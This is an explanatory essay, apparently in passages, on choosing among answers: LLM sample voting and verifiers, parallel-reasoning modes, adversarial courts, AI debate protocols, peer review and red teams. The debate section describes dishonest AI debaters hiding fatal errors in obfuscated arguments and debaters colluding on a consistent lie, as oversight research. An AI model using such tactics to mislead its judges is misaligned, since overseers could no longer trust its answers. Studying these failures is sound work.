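Voting also worked better than relying on the model's own probabilities. When Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3, choosing the sample with the highest probability helped much less than voting. With PaLM, weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability of its line of reasoning gave 74.1% accuracy, no better than counting the votes equally. The model had assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions. Agreement among the samples was more informative. Accuracy was higher on questions where more samples gave the winning answer, so a narrow win can be a sign that the answer may be wrong.

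Sampling many answers and taking a vote remains standard. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) drew 128 samples from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, for each of 12,032 multiple-choice questions. They divided the samples into 16 groups of eight and gave each group one vote. The majority was right on 40.7% of questions, and at least one group was right on 44.7%. The selection rate, the share of questions with at least one right group on which the majority was also right, was therefore 91%. The rate over individual samples would be lower, because a correct answer outvoted within its own group doesn't count towards the 44.7%. A more complex scheme, which gave more weight to groups whose samples agreed and passed the remaining weight to groups with similar reasoning, was right on 42.2% of questions.

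### Choosing without counting

Picking the most common answer works only if answers can match, and two good memos or two long proofs will never be identical. It also misses a correct answer that appears once in ten samples, even if anyone who read it would see that it was right.

One alternative is to score every sample and keep the highest-scoring one, a method known as best-of-n. The scorer is often a second model, called a verifier, trained to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues cite results from Cobbe and colleagues, in which GPT-3 fine-tuned on school mathematics solved 35% of GSM8K alone and 55% with a verifier of the same size. A good verifier can select a correct answer that most samples missed, but extra samples also give it more chances to make a mistake. If it gives a top score to one wrong solution in a hundred, and these errors are independent, there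 is a 63% chance that it will give a top score to at least one of 100 wrong solutions. Running code or checking a formal proof, where possible, avoids much of this problem.

Several attempts can often include a correct answer even when it is hard to tell which one is correct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 88.0% of the tasks on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software, in one attempt and 99.2% within four. A user gets the extra 11 points only if they can tell which attempt succeeded.

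A second alternative is to choose among partial solutions. In Tree of Thoughts, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model proposes several possible next steps, judges how promising each looks, and extends the best. If a branch fails, the search can return to an earlier point and try another. Suppose the task is to make 24 from 3, 4, 6 and 11, using each number once. Starting with 6 × 11 leaves 3, 4 and 66, which can't make 24, so the search should drop that branch. Starting with 11 − 3 leaves 8, 4 and 6, and (8 − 4) × 6 = 24. Pruning at this stage makes sense because a wrong opening strongly predicted a wrong final answer in Liao and colleagues' experiments. But the model may misjudge an unfamiliar opening and discard the only branch that works. The branches are also less independent than separate samples, because they share their early steps.

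A third alternative is to show a model all the complete answers and ask it to pick one. Sakai and colleagues cite one version, Universal Self-Consistency, in which the model picks the most coherent candidate. This works for memos and other free text, and the model can compare the reasoning as well as the conclusions. But a model that misread the question while writing may misread it again while choosing. When Sakai and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B estimate the probability that its own answers were true, the estimates were slightly worse than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, though a stronger model may well do better.

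### Parallel reasoning as a product

AI companies now sell modes that pursue several lines of reasoning at once. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes a model that uses "parallel thinking and reinforcement learning to test multiple hypotheses at once". Unlike the answers in a plain vote, these lines of reasoning can apparently influence each other. TechTalks' *What to know about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think* (2025) quotes Jack Rae of Google DeepMind saying that the parallel chains of thought "can integrate with each other".

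Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, credits parallel reasoning for Gemini 3 Deep Think's score of 41.0% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Google DeepMind's page *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* lists a score of 37.5% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro Preview under the same condition. It also shows a much larger gap on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where Gemini 3.1 Deep Think scored 84.6% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 31.1%. However, Gemini 3.1 Deep Think runs on the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that gap reflects both parallel reasoning and a better model.

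OpenAI provides a cleaner comparison. Its system card for GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, 2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model with a setting that uses "parallel test time compute", meaning parallel computation while it works on an answer. The Albanian edition of the launch announcement, *Prezantojmë GPT‑5.5* (OpenAI, 2026), gives scores for both and for the previous pair.

| Test (score in %) | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
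|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web research) | 82.7 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 90.1 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 47.6 | 50.0 | 51.7 | 52.4 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (hardest) | 27.1 | 38.0 | 35.4 | 39.6 |
| GDPval (professional work) | 83.0 | 82.0 | 84.9 | 82.3 |

GPT-5.5 Pro made over a third fewer errors than GPT-5.5 on BrowseComp, but it barely improved on the first three tiers of FrontierMath. The Tier 4 scores are consistent with a set of 48 problems, in which case Pro would have solved just two more. On GDPval, which covers work products from 44 occupations, the Pro version did slightly worse in both generations. This may be because a report or spreadsheet has no short final answer on which several attempts could agree, but that is a guess, since OpenAI doesn't describe how Pro works.

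The Pro version also costs six times as much per token as GPT-5.5, at $30 per million input tokens and $180 per million output tokens (OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Pro*). A reasonable comparison would be a vote among six ordinary GPT-5.5 answers, but the launch scores don't include one. OpenAI also offered a Pro version of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the launch announcement didn't give separate scores for it. OpenRouter, a reseller, describes it in *GPT-6 Astra Pro* as the same model using far more reasoning tokens, but doesn't say whether the extra reasoning runs in parallel.

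Neither OpenAI nor Google discloses how many lines of reasoning these modes run, whether a vote, a scorer or another model combines them, or how much each line can draw on the others before it finishes. Their results are therefore evidence that using more computation helps with hard questions, but much weaker evidence that keeping the lines of reasoning independent helps.

### Why supporters keep the answers apart

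For supporters of voting, it matters most that voters don't see each other's answers. Under Condorcet's theorem, a group has an advantage because one voter's correct answer can offset another's mistake. If voters read each other's answers first, a persuasive mistake can spread before the votes are counted.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model in which one voter is an opinion leader and each of the others copies the leader with some probability. If four of the five voters copy the leader half the time and otherwise judge for themselves, each voter is still right 60% of the time. The majority is right 97% of the time when the leader is right and 8% of the time when the leader is wrong. Overall, it is right 62% of the time, compared with 68% when nobody copies. Copying half the time therefore removes about four fifths of the benefit of voting, because the group usually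 ends up with the leader's first answer.

Isolation doesn't guarantee independence. According to the encyclopedia, people who never communicate can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, concepts or methods. Samples from one model share all its training, and even different models may have learned from much of the same text. Supporters reply that this is a reason to use more varied sources, and that letting members communicate would add another cause of shared error. They accept that discussion can also spread evidence that only one member had, which a vote alone can't do, so experiments are needed to show whether it helps on balance. They usually compromise by having everyone record an answer before the discussion begins, so that the group keeps a set of judgments the discussion couldn't have influenced.

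## The case for opposing advocates before a judge

When independent answers are put to a vote, nobody is responsible for finding flaws in the winner. Supporters of advocacy think mistakes are found more reliably when somebody gains by exposing them. They assign each side of a question to an advocate who wants to win, let the advocates attack each other's arguments, and leave the decision to a judge with no stake in it. In the memo example, one advocate would argue that "review" means a board meeting and another that it means an engineering postmortem. The second advocate would have a strong reason to mention the minute-by-minute timeline, which an assistant committed to the first reading could easily overlook.

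### Who leads the inquiry in court

Freedman (1998), in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*, describes an adversary system as one in which an impartial and fairly passive arbiter decides a case after hearing conflicting views of the facts and the law. In American and English courts, which work this way, each side's lawyers choose its witnesses and cross-examine the other side's, while the judge or jury mostly listens. In inquisitorial systems, such as those of France and Germany, the judge typically studies the case file in advance, chooses which witnesses to hear and asks most of the questions. The parties' lawyers can still propose evidence and comment on it, so the two systems differ mainly in who leads the inquiry.

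Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, thought that a judge who directs the inquiry is more likely to settle on a first answer. In a 1958 report on lawyers' professional duties, he and John Randall argued that a judge without advocates needs a provisional theory of the case to tell which testimony is relevant. Early on, the case seems to fit a familiar pattern, and the judge labels it accordingly. Testimony that fits the label then makes a strong impression and the rest gets less attention, until the provisional theory becomes the verdict. Chamberlin had described the same shift from working hypothesis to ruling theory. Fuller's remedy was to have opposing lawyers keep two readings of the case under consideration until the judge has heard everything.

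On Fuller's account, even a conscientious judge is at risk, because the problem does not depend on laziness or prejudice. But he was generalising from experience and had no data.

### Three economic models

Economists later worked out conditions under which advocacy should bring out the facts. In one model, from Paul Milgrom and John Roberts's 1986 paper *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, a party may withhold facts or speak vaguely but cannot state anything false, because the judge can verify every statement. When there is only one party, a judge who takes statements at face value will often go wrong. The judge has to treat silence as a bad sign, as a car buyer might when a seller doesn't mention fuel economy.

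Competition between advocates can make up for a judge's naivety. Milgrom and Roberts showed that even a naive judge will reach the same decision as a fully informed one if two conditions hold. Every party must know the facts, and whenever the judge is heading for a wrong decision, at least one party must prefer the right one. In a two-sided dispute, the second condition holds automatically because any mistake hurts one of the sides. That side has both the motive and the evidence to correct a wrong first reading, so it can't become the final decision.

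*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Hyun Song Shin, 1998) compares the two court procedures and finds that hearing both parties works better than a neutral investigation, even when the investigator is as well informed as the parties are on average. For example, suppose a homeowner and a builder disagree about whether the builder used the agreed materials, and each is equally likely to be right. The builder keeps the records and, when in the right, can prove it 80% of the time. The homeowner, when in the right, can prove it 40% of the time. A neutral investigator finds proof 60% of the time whoever is right, and otherwise tosses a coin, so the decision is right in 60% + 20% = 80% of cases.

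A judge who hears both parties can also draw a conclusion when neither produces proof. The judge then rules against the builder, because a builder who was right would probably have had proof. Under this rule, the homeowner wins every case in which the homeowner is right, and the builder wins 80% of those in which the builder is right, so the judge decides correctly 90% of the time. The whole gain over the investigator comes from putting the burden of proof on the better-informed party. A judge who tossed a coin when neither party had proof would be right 80% of the time, no better than the investigator, and one who put the burden on the homeowner would be right only 70% of the time.

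Neither model explains why anyone looks for evidence. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole address this in *Advocates* (1999). They assume that nobody can observe how hard an investigator works, so rewards can depend only on the decision. Suppose a court can raise the builder's fee, cut it or leave it alone. One search might find evidence for an increase, and another might find evidence for a cut. Each search costs $1,000 of effort and succeeds 40% of the time. The court changes the fee if exactly one search succeeds and leaves it alone if both or neither do.

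A single investigator who earns a reward whenever the fee changes has a 40% chance of earning it after one search and a 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% chance after both. The second search adds only eight points because the two findings cancel out if both searches succeed. If each search costs $1,000, the reward has to be at least $12,500 to make the second worthwhile, and the court then pays $6,000 on average for $2,000 of work. If searches succeeded at least half the time, no reward of this kind would get a single investigator to do both. If the court instead hires two advocates and rewards each only when their own side wins, each wins 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. A reward of about $4,170 is then enough to make each of them search, and the court pays the two a combined average of about $2,000.

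First-answer errors have a second explanation, alongside Fuller's. An investigator who has found good evidence for one conclusion may have no reason to look for evidence against it, and may even have a reason to hide any they find.

In all three models, advocates can withhold evidence but can't forge it, and the judge can tell what the evidence they present proves.

### Unequal, wasteful and misleading advocates

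Real advocates rarely have equal resources. Milgrom and Roberts's result fails if one party can't afford to find out the facts, because the judge then hears only the informed side. Defenders usually reply that this is a reason to pay for the weaker side's lawyer rather than abolish lawyers. Freedman cites the view that the right to counsel is a defendant's most precious right, because a person without a lawyer can hardly assert the others.

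A related complaint is that opposing advocates are wasteful, since both sides may double their spending and leave the judge no better informed. Dewatripont and Tirole's model is a partial answer, because in the example above the neutral investigator cost three times as much as the two advocates. But each advocate in that example could make only one search, so it doesn't cover rich litigants who keep hiring experts to offset their opponent's.

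The most serious complaint is that an advocate's job is to win, and misleading the judge often helps. Marvin Frankel, a former federal judge, wanted to restrict the confidentiality that lawyers owe their clients, and conceded that this would require changing the adversarial ethic. Freedman replies that hard-fought defences improve the evidence that reaches later courts. In one community, defence lawyers pointed out that the prosecution's drug cases rested on one officer's word. After four acquittals, the police began using hidden transmitters and marked money. Elsewhere, acquittals led investigators to look for fingerprints, and the prints on a cash drawer later cleared a man whom a witness had tentatively identified as the robber.

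These stories show that opponents can improve an investigation, but not that they do so better than an inquisitorial judge would. Freedman's foreign comparisons don't settle that either. One is a Bulgarian treason trial in which the defence lawyer announced a duty to help the prosecution and ridiculed the client's defence. The court convicted the client, who was executed, and the authorities later found the verdict wrong. The first answer went unchallenged, but the trial took place in a dictatorship, and a French or German defence lawyer would have behaved differently.

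### Debate between AI systems

Two AI debaters can at least be equally matched, because both can be copies of the same model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using such debates to supervise AI systems on questions that people can't check for themselves. The game has four steps:

1. Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
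3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, and training pushes each debater towards whatever wins.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge may feel sure after each of these statements and still be wrong, so the debate continues until one debater has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind.

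The debate follows a single line of argument and ignores the beaches, the weather and every other consideration. Irving and colleagues think one line is enough if both debaters are strong, because each picks the line most damaging to the other. They compare this to judging two professional Go players by watching one game. The winner is probably the better player, even if the spectator couldn't have evaluated any of the moves.

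Unlike lawyers, the debaters choose which answer to defend, and both may defend the same one. A debater needs to refute only one of its opponent's points to win. This rule keeps the debate short, though leaving the other points unanswered would be a mistake in a courtroom or a debating competition.

The proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The economic models didn't need this claim because their advocates couldn't lie. An AI debater can write anything, so honesty is the better strategy only if the opponent can expose a false statement to a judge who knows less than either debater. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

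### How far one checked step can reach

What they could prove is that a debate can, in principle, settle questions far beyond the judge's own reach. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but the proposer, the debater whose answer is under dispute, says seven. The challenger makes the proposer split the total into two halves, and the proposer says that four primes lie below 8 and three lie from 8 to 15. The total is false, so at least one of the halves must be too, and the challenger picks the second. The proposer then has to split that half, and so on:

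| Range in dispute | Proposer's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 only | 1 | 0 |

The judge now has to check only that the proposer's numbers add up and that 15 is not prime. Each challenge halves the range, so four challenges were enough for 16 numbers, and 40 would be enough for a trillion. If the proposer lies about the total, it must also lie about some part of it, so the challenger can keep challenging the false part until it reaches a statement that the judge can check.

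Computer scientists sort problems by how the work grows with the length of the question. Growth is polynomial if it follows a fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube, and computer scientists treat this as manageable. If the work doubles with each extra digit, the problem soon becomes impractical to solve. A judge working alone can handle problems that take polynomial time to solve. With one adviser, trustworthy or not, the judge can also handle problems whose solutions take polynomial time to check, such as a very large sudoku. Irving and colleagues proved that with two debaters who play perfectly over a polynomial number of turns, the judge can handle every problem in a class called PSPACE.

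PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include finding perfect play in a board game with a limited number of moves, and running a simulation for an astronomical number of steps when the computer never has to remember much at once. Researchers believe, but have not proved, that PSPACE is much larger than the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, because no real AI system could solve everything in PSPACE. The analogy is meant to show that the judge's ability need not limit the answers.

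The proof assumes that the challenger always knows which half is false. In the example, the challenger must know the true number of primes in every range, which is hard when the ranges are large. Irving and colleagues allowed their debaters unlimited computing power.

### Obfuscated arguments

Debaters with ordinary limits can get stuck at this point. Two years later, after studying debates between people, Barnes and Christiano described this in *Debate update* as the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater builds a long argument containing a fatal error. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can find the faulty step.

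Their illustration uses a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors but doesn't reveal them, and a widely used encryption system depends on how hard they are to find. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two statements is false but can't tell which. Repeatedly choosing a statement at random and splitting its range leads to smaller ranges, nearly all of which contain no factor, so the judge ends up checking a statement that is almost certainly true.

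Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this particular argument to fool a judge, who might realise that finding factors is hard. They worried more about physics questions, where they could build obfuscated arguments that looked just like honest ones. To build one, a debater defending a wrong answer makes many reasonable-sounding claims that together support it, each with about an even chance of being true. Some of the claims are false, but the debater need not know which.

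The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest debaters need them too. An expert who knows an answer from years of experience may still have to defend it to a layperson through a long chain of small steps, any of which could be wrong. Whether or not the argument is sound, one debater says it probably is, the other says it probably has a flaw somewhere, and whichever step the judge checks turns out to be fine. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would find a flaw if there were one, so the argument has to be either short or robust, meaning that it would take many errors to overturn it.

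### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

One reply is to give up the splitting. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proved that the debater arguing for the correct answer can expect a higher payoff than its opponent even with limited computing time. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, even though the judge might need to check only one of them. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting why every part works.

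*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) still has the proposer divide its claim into smaller ones, but changes the challenger's job. The challenger, now called the estimator, gives a probability for each smaller claim instead of having to find the false one. The proposer must then pick a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and it gains only if it is right.

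Suppose a proposer has hidden one false claim among ten, and neither debater knows which it is. The estimator can assign each claim a 90% chance of being true while holding that exactly one is false, which makes the overall conclusion false. Whichever claim the proposer picks is probably true, so the estimator's probability is off by only 0.1, or by about 0.01 if the proposer hides the flaw again among ten smaller claims. The proposer therefore gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a suitable estimator always exists and needs only moderately more computing power than the proposer, provided the number of claims at each split stays small.

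However, an estimator can use the same tactic against an honest argument. To rule this out, the honest proposer needs what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument. If each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion's probability of being wrong must be at most ρ × ε, for some modest number ρ. A proof with 100 steps, all of them necessary, has ρ = 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step could be enough to make the proof fail. The protocol would reject many such proofs even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those to proof-checking software.

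Their guarantee is also an average over many questions, and it depends on an estimator tailored to one particular proposer. The procedure that shows such an estimator exists can't be run, because it needs the true answers. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem, which three of the co-authors found and corrected.

Those three and Brown-Cohen then removed the averaging in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In this protocol, the challenger can either show that the proposer's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the proposer loses at once, or pick a supporting claim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument.

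Suppose a statistical assumption is acceptable if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. A proposer says that 66 of them do. If the assumption is unacceptable, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. A challenger who picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of hitting a false one, without knowing anything about the papers. Ten picks would catch the lie about 94% of the time. But if the proposer says that exactly 50 papers support the assumption, the protocol counts the argument as too sensitive, because one bad paper would overturn the conclusion and the challenger would have to check all 50.

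In general, one debate catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ raised to the number of levels of splitting. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that minimum is 1 in 64, but repeating the debate 300 times raises it to about 99%. Checking everything could mean judging about 970,000 claims (99 × 99 × 99). An honest proposer with a stable argument never loses, however often the debate is repeated.

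| Protocol | Debaters' computing power | What it can handle | What the proof guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Unlimited | Any problem in PSPACE | Perfect play gives the right answer |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Limited | Arguments that debaters can write out in full | The honest side has the higher expected payoff |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Limited | Stable arguments | Honesty wins on average over many questions |
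| Li and colleagues' protocol (2026) | Limited | Stable arguments | Honesty wins on each question, given enough repetitions |

Li and colleagues also proved that, for arguments that split in this way, no protocol can work with substantially fewer human judgments if it treats the judge as a black box, which it can question without knowing how the judge reaches an answer. A protocol that needs substantially fewer judgments will therefore have to make a different assumption about judges.

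### What the proofs assume about judges and learning

All four proofs assume that the judge answers the last question correctly. Irving and colleagues replaced the judge with a reliable algorithm, and the later papers use an oracle, a device that returns the right answer whenever a debater consults it. The theorems therefore show how to reduce a hard question to an easy one, but only experiments with human and AI judges can establish whether people get the easy ones right.

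Irving and colleagues list several reasons to doubt the judge. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. A judge may be able to follow any three consecutive statements but not a hundred. A judge may also keep believing an emotionally moving point after the opponent has refuted a weaker one, although under the rules that refutation should decide the debate. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges and a majority vote, or selecting and training better ones. Stable arguments offer some protection against errors in the supporting claims, but they don't help if the judge gets the final check wrong.

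Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, objected that the proofs also leave out learning. Debate is supposed to train models, but training may not find a winning honest strategy even if one exists. Earlier work mostly analysed debaters who already know how the judge decides. In Lechner and colleagues' model, debaters must infer this from verdicts and are never shown the true answers.

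One example from Lechner and colleagues amounts to a first-answer error in training. A proposer picks one of two answers and one of two arguments. The strong argument leads the judge to the right answer whatever the challenger replies, while with the weak one the judge goes along with the reply. There is a one in four chance that the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the challenger's reply then supports that answer, the judge approves it, the proposer has no incentive to change, and the pair repeat the mistake in every later round. The challenger's behaviour still counts as optimal if training considers only its worst-case number of losses, because a proposer with the right answer and the strong argument would beat any challenger every time. Lechner and colleagues fix this by counting only the losses that the challenger could have avoided.

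Lechner and colleagues constructed another example in which, even with this correction, opposing debaters are wrong in half of the rounds in the worst case, while two debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's standards make at most one mistake. They designed the example to make this point, so it doesn't show that cooperation is usually better. Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but rejected the idea because debaters with a shared reward could agree on a consistent lie.

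More worryingly, Lechner and colleagues show that a judge's mistakes can do more harm in learning from debate than wrong labels do in ordinary learning from labelled examples. In ordinary learning, k wrong labels add roughly k mistakes, plus a term that matters less as k grows. In learning from debate, on some problems a learner would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but must make a number proportional to d × k if the judge gives k wrong verdicts. On such problems, the learner's error rate may stay well above the judge's, however long it trains.

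## The case for an independent critic, from peer review to red teams

A critic needs only the question and one proposed answer, whereas debate needs two advocates and a judge, voting needs many answers, and elimination needs a good list of rivals. People who favour this approach think that most of the benefit of the more elaborate methods comes from having someone who didn't produce the answer look for what is wrong with it. In the memo example, a colleague who saw the request and the finished draft might ask why a document about a failed rollout never explains the failure. That question could prompt the assistant to reread the request, even if the colleague didn't know what kind of review the document was.

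The critic should be independent because authors find it hard to criticise their own work. An outsider lacks the affection that Chamberlin thought investigators feel for their own explanations. A critic that sees only the answer, and not the reasoning behind it, also avoids the error a model makes when it builds on its own flawed opening. A critic can also review plans, memos and long proofs, which don't suit a vote.

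### When a fault is easier to find than an answer

Suppose a university has to schedule exams for 5,000 students so that nobody has two at once. Building the timetable is hard because every choice restricts the others. But a critic who finds one student with two exams at nine on Tuesday has shown the timetable is wrong, even if they couldn't build a better one. An answer with many parts is right only if all of them are right, so one bad part is enough to reject it. Similarly, a false step invalidates a proof, and a counterexample disproves a general rule.

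Approving an answer is harder than rejecting one, because a critic who finds no fault may have missed it. Suppose 65% of a solver's answers are right and the critic never objects to a right one. If the critic catches 60% of the wrong ones, an answer that passes has an 82% chance of being right (0.65 / (0.65 + 0.35 × 0.4)). If the critic catches only 30%, the chance is 73%.

Some faults take as much work to find as the original problem took to solve. A figure miscopied from a dataset looks like any other figure until somebody checks the data. Barnes and Christiano's obfuscated arguments are an extreme case, in which a critic can know the conclusion is false and still be unable to find the bad step.

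An answer may also have no fault except that a better one exists. In the chess position that Bilalić and colleagues used, the five-move smothered mate works, and a critic could check every move without finding a mistake. The only objection is that there is also a mate in three, which the critic would have to find. The claim that a critic needs no rival answer therefore holds for answers that contradict themselves or the facts, but not for answers that are merely good enough. Sheridan and Reingold's experiment suggests that people are most likely to keep a first answer when it is good enough.

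### Peer review and planted errors

Scientific journals and conferences have made independent criticism routine. An editor sends a manuscript to two or more specialists who had no part in the work. Each reads it separately, lists its strengths and faults, and recommends whether to publish it. The authors can usually reply or revise before the editor decides. Reviewers judge whether the work is correct, new and important, but they don't have to offer a better explanation of the data.

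To measure how many errors peer reviewers miss, researchers have to plant some, because nobody knows how many an ordinary manuscript contains. In a 1998 trial at a general medical journal, Godlee and colleagues introduced eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference.

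Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers and enrolled 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Between 418 and 522 took part for each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%. Training some reviewers after the first paper, either face to face or with a self-taught package, had little effect. A Cochrane review of ten studies also concluded that training may improve error detection only slightly.

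Reviewers may do better with more specific help, such as a checklist. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers used an online checklist tool to assess reports of clinical trials and identified inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process did. However, missing information is easier to notice in a report than errors in the information it includes.

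These trials may understate how useful reviewers are. A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw can recommend rejection without listing the other eight. Schroter and colleagues' reviewers most often caught biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection reported it, compared with under 40% of those who didn't. But the reviewers who didn't recommend rejection found fewer errors overall, which means that many reviewers who were willing to see a paper published had missed serious problems in it.

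Editors usually ask more than one reviewer, but extra reviewers help less when they tend to find the same errors. Suppose a paper has nine errors and each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of finding each one. On average, one reviewer would find 2.7 errors and three would together find 5.9. If instead three of the errors are conspicuous, with a 70% chance of detection, and six are obscure, with a 10% chance, one reviewer still finds 2.7 on average, but three find only about 4.5 because they keep reporting the same conspicuous ones.

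### Two committees, one paper

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested how far its decisions depend on which reviewers a paper gets. Each time, the organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees, neither of which saw the other's reviews. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second and compares the two.

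| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

About half of the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had repeated its review with other reviewers. This figure measures how much committees agree, not how many errors reviewers find. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by counting their references would agree perfectly but choose badly. Committees can also disagree because they find different things interesting, even if neither has missed anything. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in scores reflected individual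 reviewers' personal opinions, after correcting for some reviewers being generally harsher than others.

After the 2021 experiment, the organisers showed the disputed papers' reviews to the senior committee members who had handled them and asked what had happened. In 48% of responses, the members said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. But in some cases one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. The organisers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because they judged that each had a fatal flaw. Reviewers also flagged papers for ethical concerns, 23 in one set of committees and 22 in the other, with only three papers in common.

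The critics were also reluctant to change their first answers. Committee members stood by their decision in 45% of responses and thought the other committee had been right in only 7%. Only about one in seven of those who saw a real disagreement conceded. About half should have conceded if one side had been right in every real dispute and both sides had replied equally often. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that opinions may be hard to change once formed, but they also note that the most diligent members may have been the most likely to respond, and that some disputes were matters of taste.

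Cortes and Lawrence also followed the 2014 papers for seven years. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations was 0.05, which was not significant. Among rejected papers they could trace to publication elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. This is roughly what we would expect if faults are easier to recognise than merit. However, citations are a crude measure of quality, and the narrower range of scores among accepted papers would weaken any correlation.

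### Red teams and the Abbottabad estimate

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use red teams, groups that attack a plan, estimate or system to expose its weaknesses. A red team might act as the enemy in a rehearsal of a military operation, or look for another way to read the evidence behind an intelligence estimate. A peer reviewer can conclude that a paper is sound, but a red team is instructed to argue against whatever it is given. Its objections are therefore useful, but its overall verdict is hard to interpret.

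In early 2011, US officials had to decide whether Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reconstructs the debate from published accounts. Intelligence officers had reportedly found the compound by following a man they believed had once carried messages for bin Laden. The man had said in a phone call that he was "with the same people as before". This suggested he was working for al-Qaeda again, but the analysts might have misinterpreted it. Much of the evidence also fitted a different terrorist leader, a drug dealer or some other rich recluse.

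President Obama asked his advisers in March how likely it was that bin Laden was there. The head of the CIA team pursuing him put the chance as high as 95%. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director of intelligence, said 60%. Most of the others said about 80%, and the lowest estimate, which different accounts put at 30 or 40%, came from a red team told to question the evidence. Morell thought the estimates differed because of people's past experience, since they all had the same intelligence. He had worked on the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and had become wary of drawing conclusions from partial information.

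Obama complained that the discussion was giving him "not more certainty but more confusion" and decided that the odds were about 50/50. Friedman and Zeckhauser think this was a mistake. They argue that anyone who has to act on several estimates should average them, weighting the more credible ones more heavily. Estimates of 40% and 80% average 60% if they seem equally credible, and 67% if the higher one seems twice as credible. Four of the figures Obama heard (40, 60, 80 and 95%) average 69%.

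Without the red team's 40%, the average is 78%. To reach 50%, Obama would have had to give the red team's figure about three quarters of the total weight and divide the rest equally among the other three. Friedman and Zeckhauser think it deserved less weight than the others, because the team had instructions to lean in one direction. In a 2014 interview carried by the Florida radio station WUSF, Friedman said that Obama had in effect given the most weight to the least credible estimates.

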